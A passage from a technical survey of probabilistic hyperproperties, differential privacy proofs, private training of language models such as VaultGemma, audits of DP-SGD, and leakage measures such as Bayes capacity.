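The thread calculation assumes that a fair coin picks the next thread. The probabilities of such choices are often unknown, especially when a user or an attacker makes them. A Markov decision process (MDP) represents these choices as actions. Each state has one or more actions, and each action has its own transition probabilities. A scheduler is a rule for choosing actions, and fixing one turns the MDP into a Markov chain. A scheduler may have memory, meaning its choice can depend on the run so far, and it may choose at random.

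Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism*, extended HyperPCTL to MDPs by quantifying over schedulers first and states second:

```
∀σ. ∀s(σ). ∀s′(σ). (init_s ∧ init_s′) → P(F a_s) = P(F a_s′)
```

This is the earlier formula, now required to hold under every scheduler σ. Their example has two actions, α and β. A scheduler that always picks α makes the public output depend on whether a secret number is positive, while one that always picks β leaks nothing. The system is therefore insecure if an attacker controls the choice, but its owner could make it safe by always picking β. Replacing ∀σ with ∃σ expresses the owner's requirement that at least one scheduler be safe.

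The attacker's version can be too strict, because a scheduler in this logic can base its choices on the whole state, including the secret. Suppose action α always outputs 1 and action β always outputs 0, whatever the secret is. A scheduler that picks α for one secret and β for the other makes the output reveal the secret. The formula then fails, even if a real attacker would already have to know the secret to choose this way.

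PHL (Probabilistic Hyper Logic), which Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, developed independently, can limit the comparison to suitable schedulers. It quantifies over schedulers and then over the runs that each one makes possible:

```
∀σ. ∀σ′. (∀π:σ. ∀π′:σ′. G (l_π ↔ l_π′))
         → P(F terminate_σ) = P(F terminate_σ′)
```

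Here the schedulers supply both the high and the low inputs. The formula means that any two schedulers with the same low inputs give the same probability of termination. If the choice between α and β is a low input, it must be the same under both schedulers, so it can no longer signal the secret.

PHL has uses beyond secrecy. One example is checking whether a driver raises the probability of an accident by entering the opposite lane when a car is approaching. The formula compares two schedulers that differ only in whether the driver does this.

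### What algorithms can decide

Model checking is undecidable for both logics when schedulers can use memory and randomness. It becomes decidable for memoryless deterministic schedulers, which always pick the same action in the same state, because a finite model has only finitely many of them. A model with 40 states and two actions in each still has about a trillion such schedulers.

| Logic | Model | Model checking |
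|---|---|---|
| HyperPCTL | Markov chain | polynomial in the chain, PSPACE-hard in the formula |
| HyperPCTL and PHL | MDP, all schedulers | undecidable |
| HyperPCTL and PHL | MDP, memoryless deterministic schedulers | decidable |
| Disintegration logic, full | Markov chain | undecidable |
| Disintegration logic, linear fragment | Markov chain | polynomial in the chain, exponential in the formula |
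| Disintegration logic, qualitative fragment | Markov chain | a tower of exponentials |

When schedulers are restricted to memoryless deterministic ones, model checking a HyperPCTL formula with a single scheduler quantifier is NP-complete if the quantifier is ∃ and coNP-complete if it is ∀.

Ruling out memory and randomness in schedulers can also change the answer. Ábrahám and colleagues describe a state where action α leads to a goal and action β stays in the same state. A scheduler that always picks α reaches the goal with probability 1, as does a memoryless one that picks α with probability 0.01 at every step. A scheduler that always picks β never reaches it. To reach the goal with probability exactly 0.5, a scheduler has to choose between α and β with equal probability at the first step and, if it picks β, remember to keep picking it.

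Dimitrova and colleagues keep the general schedulers and accept that some questions remain open. They use one procedure to try to prove formulas that quantify over schedulers only with ∀. It replaces the separate schedulers with a single combined one that has more information. If the formula holds for every combined scheduler, it also holds for every set of separate ones. They use a second procedure to try to refute the formula by searching for counterexamples among schedulers with limited memory.

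Disintegration logic is undecidable even on Markov chains, because conditioning on a history has much the same effect as fixing a scheduler's choices. The linear fragment avoids undecidability by allowing only tests of whether two probabilities are equal or whether a probability is 1. These tests can express Gray's definition, so it can be checked in polynomial time for a fixed formula. The equation in Gray's definition must hold after infinitely many histories, but each history contributes only a finite list of numbers, and the test on these lists is linear. Once enough histories pass, every other history must pass too, because its list is a linear combination of theirs. Carelli and Finkbeiner report no experiments with the algorithm.

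The qualitative fragment compares conditional probabilities only with 0 and 1, so "with positive probability" replaces "there is". This can make a problem easier. For some kinds of random machine, no algorithm can decide whether there is an input sequence that the machine accepts with positive probability, but an algorithm can decide whether a randomly generated sequence has a positive chance of being such a sequence.

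### Comparing probabilities without pairing runs

Many useful requirements compare only the probabilities of reaching certain states. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for such requirements that covers schedulers with memory and randomness. Once the schedulers are fixed, each probability can be calculated separately on the original model, so there is no need to combine copies of it.

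Their first example is John von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin toss from a biased coin. Toss twice, return the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. With a fixed bias, 01 and 10 are equally likely. Now suppose the probability of 0 can vary between 0.59 and 0.61 from one toss to the next. The method checks how unfair the result can become:

1. Give a reward of 1 for ending with 01 and −1 for ending with 10, so that the expected reward is P(01) − P(10).
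2. Calculate the highest and lowest expected reward under any scheduler, which is a standard problem.
3. Compare both values with the permitted difference.

Depending on the scheduler, the difference between the two outcomes' probabilities ranges from about −0.042 to 0.042, so in the worst case one outcome is 52.1% likely and the other 47.9%. The two probabilities are not exactly equal under every scheduler, but they always stay within 0.05 of each other.

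Restricting schedulers to memoryless deterministic ones makes full HyperPCTL decidable but makes these simpler problems harder. A general scheduler can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between the strategies that maximize and minimize the difference between two probabilities, so it can achieve every value in between. To decide whether the probabilities can be equal, an algorithm only has to check whether 0 lies between those extremes. Memoryless deterministic schedulers may achieve only a few scattered values, and deciding whether one of them is 0 is NP-complete.

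The general method has to track which target sets a run has already reached, so in the worst case its running time is exponential in the number of sets. It takes polynomial time in any of three cases:

- The number of different target sets is fixed.
- Runs never leave a target state once they reach it.
- Every probability in the formula has its own scheduler.

*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler et al., 2026) extends the method to combinations of several comparisons and to states that a run visits infinitely often. In one example, processes in a ring pass tokens to their neighbours, and tokens that meet merge into one. The usual requirement is that a single token eventually remains. A ring with a faulty process that never passes its token on still meets this requirement, but it fails the stronger one that neighbouring processes be equally likely to hold a token infinitely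 often.

They also show that some formulas with a quantifier alternation are easy to check. For example,

```
∀σ₁. ∃σ₂. P(F a) under σ₁ = P(F b) under σ₂
```

holds exactly when the range of values achievable for a lies within the range achievable for b. This takes four optimizations, two for each range. Whether the same approach works for longer alternations is an open question.

The table compares the new tool with two earlier ones, HyperPAYNT and HyperProb, on one core of a laptop with a one-hour time limit. The coin problems use a version of von Neumann's method that tosses a coin many times and returns the first result if the numbers of zeros and ones are equal. In the robot problem, a janitor may block a robot's route, and the question is whether the janitor's behaviour affects the robot's chance of reaching its goal.

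| Problem | States | New tool | HyperPAYNT | HyperProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two threads, secrets 10 and 20 | 252 | under 1 s | under 1 s | 112 s |
| Two threads, secrets 20 and 5,000 | 60,012 | under 1 s | 1,076 s | out of memory |
| Timing attack, separate schedulers | 1,425,379 | 560 s | over 1 h | not supported |
| Biased coin, 200 tosses | 39,803 | 11 s | over 1 h | over 1 h |
| Biased coin, 400 tosses | 159,603 | 1,761 s | over 1 h | out of memory |
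| Robot on a 200 × 200 grid | 7,979,603 | 53 s | over 1 h | not supported |
| Token ring, 20 processes | 1,048,575 | 559 s | not supported | out of memory |

The number of states does not predict the running time well. The coin problems are slow because their models contain many loops, which delay convergence. In the timing attack, almost all of the 560 seconds went into building the model. The security tests cover only one pair of secrets and one observable outcome, whereas a full proof of noninterference would have to repeat them for every combination.

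The earlier tools consider only memoryless deterministic schedulers, so they can miss violations that occur under more general ones. In four of seven small benchmarks, the requirement held for all memoryless deterministic schedulers but failed for general schedulers.

None of these tools can handle a language model directly. A Markov chain of its replies needs a separate state for each possible partial reply, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows 2.5 billion sequences of two tokens. For systems this large, the practical alternative is to estimate the probabilities from sampled runs.

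## Differential privacy and proofs by coupling

Probabilistic noninterference is too strict for published statistics. A hospital that publishes how many of its patients have diabetes wants the number to depend on the patients' records. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, lets the result depend on each person's record, but only slightly.

Let M be a program that uses random numbers, and call two datasets adjacent if they differ in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set E of outputs,

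P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. If both are 0, the two distributions are equal, which is probabilistic noninterference with one person's record as the high input. The data would then be useless, because we can turn any dataset into any other by changing one person's record at a time, and if no single change affects the output distribution, that distribution must be the same for every dataset. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one person can change a probability by a factor of at most 1.11, but 100 people together can change it by a factor of up to about 22,000, so the results can reflect large groups while hiding individuals.

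The δ allows for rare failures. De Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* that a program may publish the entire database with probability δ and still meet the definition. A program that publishes the record of one randomly chosen person out of 1,000 meets it with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, although it exposes somebody every time. A sensible δ is therefore far smaller than one divided by the number of people.

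*Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (2014) calls differential privacy a quantitative 2-safety property. It compares output distributions rather than single outputs, as one would for a lender that decides partly at random.

### Adding noise to a count

The Laplace mechanism, the standard way to publish a count privately, adds random noise with scale 1/ε. In the version for whole numbers, the probability of adding ν is proportional to e^(−ε|ν|). With ε = ln 2, or about 0.69, each step further from 0 halves the probability. Suppose 10 patients in D have a certain condition, and D′ has one more such patient.

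| Published number | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if the true count is 10 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/24 |
| Probability if the true count is 11 | 1/24 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

The two probabilities in each column differ by a factor of exactly 2, so no output is more than twice as likely on one dataset as on the other. Someone who initially thought the two counts equally likely can be at most two-thirds sure which count is correct after seeing the result. The published number is within 2 of the true count five times out of six, which is accurate enough for a count in the thousands.

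If the hospital answers ten such questions about the same patients, the factors multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Equivalently, the ε values add up. This is the sequential composition theorem, and it is why people speak of a privacy budget that each answer uses up. Further processing of a published answer does not increase the total ε as long as it does not use the original data again.

### Couplings with a cost

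A coupling of two random runs is a joint distribution that preserves the distribution of each. For example, we can couple two fair coin tosses so that they always agree, even if the real coins are independent. If two results can be coupled so that they always agree, they have the same distribution. The published counts in the table have different distributions, so no exact coupling can make them always agree.

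An approximate coupling allows the paired outcomes to have different probabilities, at a cost. In the version that Albarghouthi and Hsu (2018), in *Synthesizing Coupling Proofs of Differential Privacy*, use to explain the idea, a pair with cost c consists of two outcomes whose probabilities are within a factor of e^c of each other. The two noisy counts can be coupled in several ways:

- Use the same noise in both runs. If the noise is 3, the runs publish 13 and 14. The paired outcomes are equally likely, so this costs nothing, but the outputs differ by 1.
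- Shift the noise in the second run by 1. If the noise is 3 in the first run and 2 in the second, both publish 13. Noise of 2 is twice as likely as noise of 3, so this costs ln 2, which is ε.

The second coupling proves that the mechanism is private. Every run on D that publishes 13 has a partner on D′ that also publishes 13, and their probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^ε. The same holds for every other output, and adding up the probabilities of the outputs in E gives the bound in the definition.

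*Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) gives a general rule for the Laplace mechanism. If the true values are v₁ and v₂, we can make the second noisy value exceed the first by exactly k, using |k + v₁ − v₂| · ε of the privacy budget. With v₁ = 10 and v₂ = 11, k = 0 uses ε and k = 1 uses none. A proof can therefore use privacy budget to make the two noisy values differ by a chosen amount, as well as to make them equal.

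### Proofs in apRHL

The program logic apRHL extends relational Hoare logic to approximate couplings. Its basic statement, or judgment, is

⊢ c₁ ~⟨ε, δ⟩ c₂ : Φ ⟹ Ψ

This means that if the programs c₁ and c₂ start in memories that satisfy the relation Φ, we can couple their results with privacy parameters (ε, δ) so that every pair satisfies the relation Ψ. To prove that a program c is private, we use c for both programs, let Φ mean that the datasets are adjacent, and let Ψ mean that the outputs are equal.

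The sequence rule combines the proofs of two consecutive steps:

```
⊢ c₁  ~⟨ε, δ⟩   c₂   : Φ  ⟹ Ψ′
⊢ c₁′ ~⟨ε′, δ′⟩ c₂′  : Ψ′ ⟹ Ψ
──────────────────────────────────────────────
⊢ c₁; c₁′ ~⟨ε + ε′, δ + δ′⟩ c₂; c₂′ : Φ ⟹ Ψ
```

Suppose a program publishes a noisy count x of diabetics and then a noisy count y of some other group, chosen after looking at x. The first step establishes Ψ′, "the datasets are adjacent and x is the same in both runs", with privacy parameter ε. Since x is the same, both runs choose the same second group, and we can make y the same with privacy parameter ε′. The parameters add up to ε + ε′, so the rule yields the composition theorem. The rule is more general than the theorem because Ψ′ can be any relation between the two runs, even one that doesn't require any values to be equal.

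Self-composition is enough for proofs that only ever make values equal. *Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* transforms a randomized program into one without probabilities that simulates two runs. As Yavuz (2026) summarizes in *Verifying Differential Privacy in TLA+ via Self-Products*, the new program handles Laplace noise by picking any value, giving it to both copies, and raising a privacy-loss counter by ε times the difference between the two true values. If the outputs are always equal and the counter never exceeds the privacy budget, the original program is differentially private. Standard tools can check both conditions.

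### When composition gives too weak a bound

The sparse vector technique goes through a long list of queries and reports only the few whose answers exceed a threshold. Its core, Above Threshold, stops at the first one. Let noise(a) be a random whole number ν with probability proportional to e^(−a|ν|), and suppose one person can change each answer by at most 1:

```
T := threshold + noise(ε/2)
for each query q, in order:
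    S := q(data) + noise(ε/4)
    if S ≥ T: return the position of q
return "none"
```

Making S equal in both runs adds ε/4 to the privacy bound for each query, so composition gives a bound of 250ε for 1,000 queries. Yet the program is ε-differentially private for any number of queries, intuitively because it reveals only where it stopped.

Barthe and colleagues prove this pointwise, that is, separately for each possible output i. They show that the two runs have an ε-approximate coupling in which, if the first run returns i, so does the second. This gives P(first run returns i) ≤ e^ε · P(second run returns i), and if this holds for every i, the program is private. The coupling can differ for each i because only the resulting inequalities have to be combined. In the table, the subscripts mark the first and second run.

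| Step | Coupling | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy threshold | T₂ = T₁ + 1 | ε/2 |
| Queries before i | same noise, so S₂ ≤ S₁ + 1 | 0 |
| Query i | S₂ = S₁ + 1 | at most ε/2 |

Before query i, the first run stays below its threshold, so S₁ < T₁. Then S₂ ≤ S₁ + 1 < T₁ + 1 = T₂, and the second run doesn't stop early either. At query i, S₁ ≥ T₁ implies S₂ ≥ T₂, so both runs stop there. This step adds up to ε/2 to the privacy loss because the true answers may differ by 1 in the wrong direction, in which case the noise has to shift by 2. Setting the two thresholds one apart adds another ε/2. The threshold is not secret, and the proof shifts it only so that the queries before i add no privacy loss.

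The proof breaks if the program returns the noisy answer S, as did one published variant that was thought to be private. The coupling makes the two noisy answers differ by 1 at query i, so they cannot also be equal, as the proof would now require. If the program also returns the position, we can check that privacy itself fails. Suppose that the answers to the first m queries are all 0 in D and all 1 in D′, the next answer is 0 in both, and the program stops there and returns 0. The threshold must then have been 0 or lower, with all m earlier noisy answers below it. Each of those noisy answers is e^(ε/4) times as likely to fall below the threshold when the true answer is 0 as when it is 1. With m = 400, this output is therefore e^(100ε) times as likely under D as under D′. Barthe and colleagues note that adding fresh noise to the returned answer repairs the program, for a total privacy loss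 of 2ε.

Mistakes of this kind were common. Albarghouthi and Hsu report that researchers proposed the sparse vector technique in at least six slightly different forms, each with a proof of privacy, and that only two of the proofs were correct.

### Finding couplings automatically

The hard part of a coupling proof is choosing the coupling at each random step. Albarghouthi and Hsu treat this as a game in which the prover picks the couplings and wins if the outputs match and the total privacy loss stays within a budget of ε. Their tool searches for a strategy that wins on some sample inputs, tries to prove that it wins on all inputs, and uses any counterexample to improve the next attempt.

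Their example is Report Noisy Max, which adds noise to several counts and publishes which one is highest. The obvious strategy is to make each noisy count equal in the two runs being compared. This adds ε/2 per count to the privacy bound, so three counts give 1.5ε. A better strategy is to treat one possible winner at a time and add to the bound only for that count, which keeps the total at ε for any number of counts. The tool produced the first fully automatic proofs for Report Noisy Max, the sparse vector technique and the exponential mechanism, which privately chooses among non-numeric options.

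### Training models privately

Language models can repeat passages from their training data. The usual way to limit this is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each, which is the direction in which to change the model's weights to improve on that example. DP-SGD adds two precautions, in steps 2 and 3:

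1. Put each example in the batch with a fixed probability q, independently of the others.
2. Calculate each example's gradient separately, and shorten any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. Use the result to update the weights.

One example can change the sum by at most C, just as one patient can change a count by at most 1, and the noise hides this difference. Privacy loss accumulates over the rounds, but specialized accounting methods give much tighter bounds on the total than simple addition does. Choosing batches at random also reduces the loss, because most rounds do not use a given example. Once training ends, using the weights in any way causes no further privacy loss for the training data. DP-SGD does not protect what users later type into the model.

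The guarantee depends on what counts as one example. VaultGemma, a language model that Google released in September 2025, has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. One sequence can therefore change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most about 7.4 (ignoring δ). Sinha and McKenna explain in Google's announcement, *VaultGemma* (2025), that the model essentially has not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many.

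The guarantee applies to each sequence, not to each document or person. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), adds that the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though most sources supplied a document fewer than three times, and that the guarantee treats each copy separately. If a short document appears in seven sequences, applying the bound seven times allows a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is too weak to be useful. A person whose home address appears on a hundred web pages gets no meaningful protection.

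Sinha and McKenna agree that protecting each user's data as a whole would be better when it is clear which data belong to whom. That is often clear for email but not for web pages. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) therefore uses user-level privacy for a collection of company emails and example-level privacy for mathematical web pages. An ε of 2 limits the influence of all of a user's emails together in the first case, but of only a single training example in the second.

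### Errors and machine-checked code

Even a correct proof of an algorithm gives little assurance about code that generates the noise incorrectly. The Laplace mechanism assumes exact numbers, but computers usually approximate fractions with floating-point numbers, which are unevenly spaced. Adding noise to 10 can then produce values that adding noise to 11 never produces, and an observer who sees one of them knows the true count. De Medeiros and colleagues write that such approximations have led to critical breaches of privacy.

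Their own library, SampCert, avoids the problem by using only whole numbers and exact fractions. More than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean, a proof assistant, establish that its programs generate Laplace and Gaussian noise with exactly the right probabilities. Amazon Web Services uses these generators in its privacy products, and the Gaussian generator ran more than twice as fast as an earlier implementation of the same algorithm. The company had not deployed SampCert's verified queries because they were harder to fit into its existing database. The proofs do not rule out leaks through running time, and they assume that the operating system supplies truly random bytes.

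A privacy library also has to keep track of the budget. Haselwarter, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) present a logic called Clutch-DP in *Modular Verification of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic (Extended Version)*. It treats the budget as a resource that each step of a proof can use up. They used it to verify a filter that blocks a computation if too little budget remains, and a cache that returns the old noisy answer to a repeated question, which uses no more budget. The proofs, checked in the proof assistant Rocq, also cover the sparse vector technique. The verified programs are written in a small research language and imitate the Python library OpenDP, but OpenDP's own code was not verified.

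Machine checking has since spread to newer mechanisms. *Pure-DP Statistical Query Release at the Conjectured Square-Root Rate* (2026) comes with Lean proofs of the privacy and accuracy of two mechanisms that answer many queries together. A draft library, *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026), covers a variant of differential privacy that is often used to add up the privacy loss of DP-SGD.

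### Auditing DP-SGD

An audit looks for violations by training many times on each of two adjacent datasets and trying to guess from each result which dataset was used. If the claim is ε = 2 with a negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly reports a person's presence 1% of the time can correctly detect it at most 7.4% of the time. An attacker who detects it 20% of the time with the same rate of false reports shows that the true ε is at least ln 20, or about 3. A failed attack does not confirm the claim, since a better attack may exist.

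In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only the finished model's outputs. Auditors who also see every update to the weights can mount stronger attacks. In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) audited four published DP-SGD methods this way, three of which rely on Meta's widely used library Opacus. All four leaked more than the standard analysis allows. The researchers used small datasets because such audits take a lot of computation.

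Wang and colleagues trace the excess to implementations that divide the noisy sum of gradients by the actual or expected batch size, a step the standard analysis doesn't cover. If D′ has one more record than D, the divisor may differ, which changes the amount of noise that remains. For 1,000 and 1,001 records in a single batch, the difference is 0.1%, far too small to notice in one coordinate. But an attacker who knows both datasets can subtract the gradients and measure the noise across all coordinates. With 100 million coordinates, the measurement is accurate to about 0.007%. This is why the leak grows with the size of the model. In one case, Wang and colleagues calculate that an attacker who misses half of the positive cases can keep the false-alarm rate below 20%. Under the standard analysis, that rate would be above 40%.

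Earlier audits found no violations, but according to Wang and colleagues, those audits mostly tested the version without the division. Dividing by a constant fixed in advance would be harmless, because it only processes a result that is already private. The error also matters less if adjacent datasets have the same size. VaultGemma's guarantee compares the real dataset with one in which a sequence is blanked out, so the expected batch size is the same in both.

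### Large language models trained with DP-SGD

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) reports that, as of January 2025, the largest models trained with differential privacy had hundreds of millions of parameters. When Google released VaultGemma, which has one billion parameters, it was the largest openly available model trained privately from the start. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has also privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters for internal use. Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, so the model may still repeat what it memorized before fine-tuning.

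DP-SGD works best with small models and huge batches. VaultGemma's noise has a standard deviation of 0.61C in each of about a billion coordinates, so the noise vector has a length of roughly 19,000C. The gradients of 1,000 sequences add up to at most 1,000C, which is far smaller than the noise. Google used about 518,000 sequences per batch, for 100,000 rounds.

The table compares the result with Gemma 3 1B, a newer Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages.

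| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna report that VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe. The largest loss is in general knowledge, which makes sense if the model can learn only facts that appear in many training sequences.

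Google also ran a black-box test, which gave a model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether the model continued with the next 50. The test detected no memorization in VaultGemma, but some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy. It would not detect a model that reveals a fact in different words, so the proof is still the main evidence for privacy.

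In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues studied how privacy affects factual accuracy. They fine-tuned the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles written after its original training, with differential privacy protecting each sequence of 512 tokens. They then had it write articles on the same topics and measured the share of claims that an automatic checker found correct.

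| Fine-tuning | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |

Private fine-tuning lost most of the benefit even with these weak guarantees, although the loss at ε = 16 on the AI articles was not statistically significant. An ε of 8 allows a factor of about 3,000, and an ε of 16 allows almost 9 million. Human annotators also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. The private models tended to make up false claims rather than leave out facts they had not learned.

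Better use of public data can recover some quality. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* describes a method that privately chooses which public texts to pretrain on. For the mathematical web pages, it lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 13% at ε = 1. But perplexity does not reliably indicate factual accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues found that their private models often had lower perplexity than the non-private one while getting more facts wrong.

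## Measuring how much leaks from a trained model

Quantitative information flow measures leakage directly, by how much an observation improves an attacker's chance of guessing a secret. Differential privacy instead limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result, and most language models come without that guarantee.

### Secrets and channels

The attacker starts with a prior, a probability for each possible value of the secret. A channel is a table that gives the probability of each observation given each value of the secret. Leakage is the attacker's chance of guessing the secret after the observation, divided by the chance before it.

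For example, suppose the secret is two random bits and a program reveals their parity, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

| Secret | Parity 0 | Parity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |

Before seeing the parity, the attacker guesses correctly with probability 1/4. Afterwards only two values remain, so the probability is 1/2. The leakage is a factor of 2, or one bit if we take the base-2 logarithm.

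Channels can also be random. In randomized response, a technique for sensitive surveys, people answer a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely otherwise. If yes and no are equally likely, believing the answer raises the attacker's chance of guessing the truth from 1/2 to 3/4, a factor of 3/2. But if the true answer is "no" for 90% of people, the attacker does best by guessing "no" whatever the person answers. That guess is right 90% of the time with or without the answer, so nothing leaks to this attacker.

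A channel leaks nothing to anyone if all its rows are identical. This condition is probabilistic noninterference, which *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) equates with differential privacy at ε = 0.

### Gain functions and Bayes capacity

Attackers may not need the exact secret. A gain function g(w, x) gives the value to the attacker of taking action w when the secret is x. With prior π and channel C, the attacker's best expected gain before and after the observation is

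```
V(π)    = max_w Σ_x π_x · g(w, x)
V(π, C) = Σ_y max_w Σ_x π_x · C_xy · g(w, x)
```

The g-leakage is the second value divided by the first. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020) describes gain functions for attackers who have several tries or who only need to come close. In the parity example, an attacker with two tries goes from a 1/2 chance of guessing the secret to certainty, while an attacker who wants only the first bit gains nothing.

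Since nobody can list every attacker, it is useful to have a bound that covers them all. Bayes capacity is the sum of the largest entries in each column:

capacity(C) = Σ_y max_x C_xy

The sum of the column maxima is 1 + 1 = 2 for the parity program and 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2 for randomized response. If gains are never negative, leakage cannot exceed this sum for any attacker or prior. Replacing every entry in the column for an observation y with the largest, M_y, cannot lower the attacker's expected gain from that observation. The gain becomes M_y · Σ_x π_x · g(w, x), which is at most M_y · V(π). Summing over the columns and dividing by V(π) gives the bound. An attacker who starts with a uniform prior and tries to guess the exact secret reaches this bound.

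The bound fails when gains can be negative. Suppose an attacker wins 1 for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong one and may decline to guess. Before seeing the randomized response, the attacker's best expected gain is 0. After seeing it, the best expected gain is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, so the gain increases by an infinite factor.

Bayes capacity averages over observations, whereas ε depends only on the most revealing one. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) shows that methods with the same ε can have very different capacities in surveys where people add noise to their own answers. Suppose there are 50 possible answers and ε is about 4.6, so e^ε = 99. One method reports the true answer with probability 99/148 and otherwise reports one of the others at random. A second method maps the 50 answers at random to a single bit, then reports that bit with noise. By the paper's formulas,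 the capacities are about 33 and 2. An attacker who starts with no idea of the answer guesses it correctly 67% of the time under the first method and 4% under the second. The second method also gives the survey's organizers much less information.

### Secrets in a trained model

In a membership inference attack, the secret is whether a particular record was in the training data, while in a reconstruction attack it is the record itself. The secret can also be one attribute of a person whose other details the attacker knows, or a prompt that someone typed into the trained model.

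The same guarantee can be weak for one of these secrets and strong for another. Training with ε = 2 and a negligible δ limits the leakage of anything that only one record contains to a factor of e², or about 7.4. An attacker who starts with an even chance of guessing membership may still end up guessing correctly 88% of the time. But an attacker who starts with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a home address can raise it to only about seven in a million.

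Farokhi and Kaafar (2020), in *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning*, treat the membership bit as the secret and the trained parameters as the observation. They measure leakage by mutual information, the average number of bits that the observation reveals about the secret. They prove that leakage falls to zero as the training set grows, because each record then has less influence on the result. The proof assumes a single best model. This assumption generally fails for neural networks, since swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the outputs.

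They also point out that an attacker who can only query the model learns no more than one who has the parameters. This follows from the data processing inequality, under which nothing computed from an observation can reveal more than the observation does.

### Choosing noise against reconstruction

In federated learning, participants keep their data and send gradients to a central server. Whoever runs the server can then search for images that would have produced the same gradients. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (Biswas, Dras and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of noise that make this harder. Gaussian noise changes each coordinate of the gradient independently. Von Mises-Fisher noise changes the gradient's direction but not its length.

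They trained a network with 13,700 parameters to recognize handwritten digits and set the two kinds of noise to the same ε. The reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the original and reconstructed images, so a larger error means better protection.

| ε | Accuracy, Gaussian | Accuracy, von Mises-Fisher | Reconstruction error, Gaussian | Reconstruction error, von Mises-Fisher |
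|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 86.6% | 33.0% | 3.92 | 4.40 |
| 10.9 | 90.0% | 59.5% | 3.26 | 4.36 |
| 112 | 91.6% | 75.4% | 2.89 | 4.34 |

Von Mises-Fisher noise at ε = 112 protected the images better than Gaussian noise at ε = 0.49, even though the higher ε implies far less privacy. Bayes capacity predicted reconstruction error better than ε did, since settings with similar capacities had similar errors whichever noise was used.

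The accuracies show that the better protection partly reflects a less useful gradient, but this is probably not the whole explanation. With batches of 16 images instead of 128, one setting of each kind of noise gave nearly the same accuracy, 68% for Gaussian and 67% for von Mises-Fisher. The von Mises-Fisher noise still protected somewhat better, with an error of 4.04 compared with 3.85 for Gaussian.

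Capacity is practical to calculate here because only the last step, adding the noise, is random. The earlier steps turn data into gradients deterministically and cannot raise the capacity. However, capacity is an upper bound over all attackers, and a particular attack may succeed more often against the mechanism with the lower capacity. The main comparison used one attack on a very small network. Biswas and colleagues recommend using capacity alongside ε.

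### Estimating leakage from samples

Nobody can write down the channel of a large model, so we have to estimate its leakage from samples. The simplest method counts how often each observation occurs with each secret. This fails when there are many possible observations. If the observations are whole paragraphs, almost every one occurs only once, so each paragraph wrongly appears to identify its secret.

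Romanelli and colleagues instead train a classifier to choose the best guess for each observation, then measure its average gain on new samples. The estimate has two sources of error:

- The classifier may be worse than the best possible attacker, which makes the leakage look too small.
- The new samples may be unrepresentative, which can push the estimate either way.

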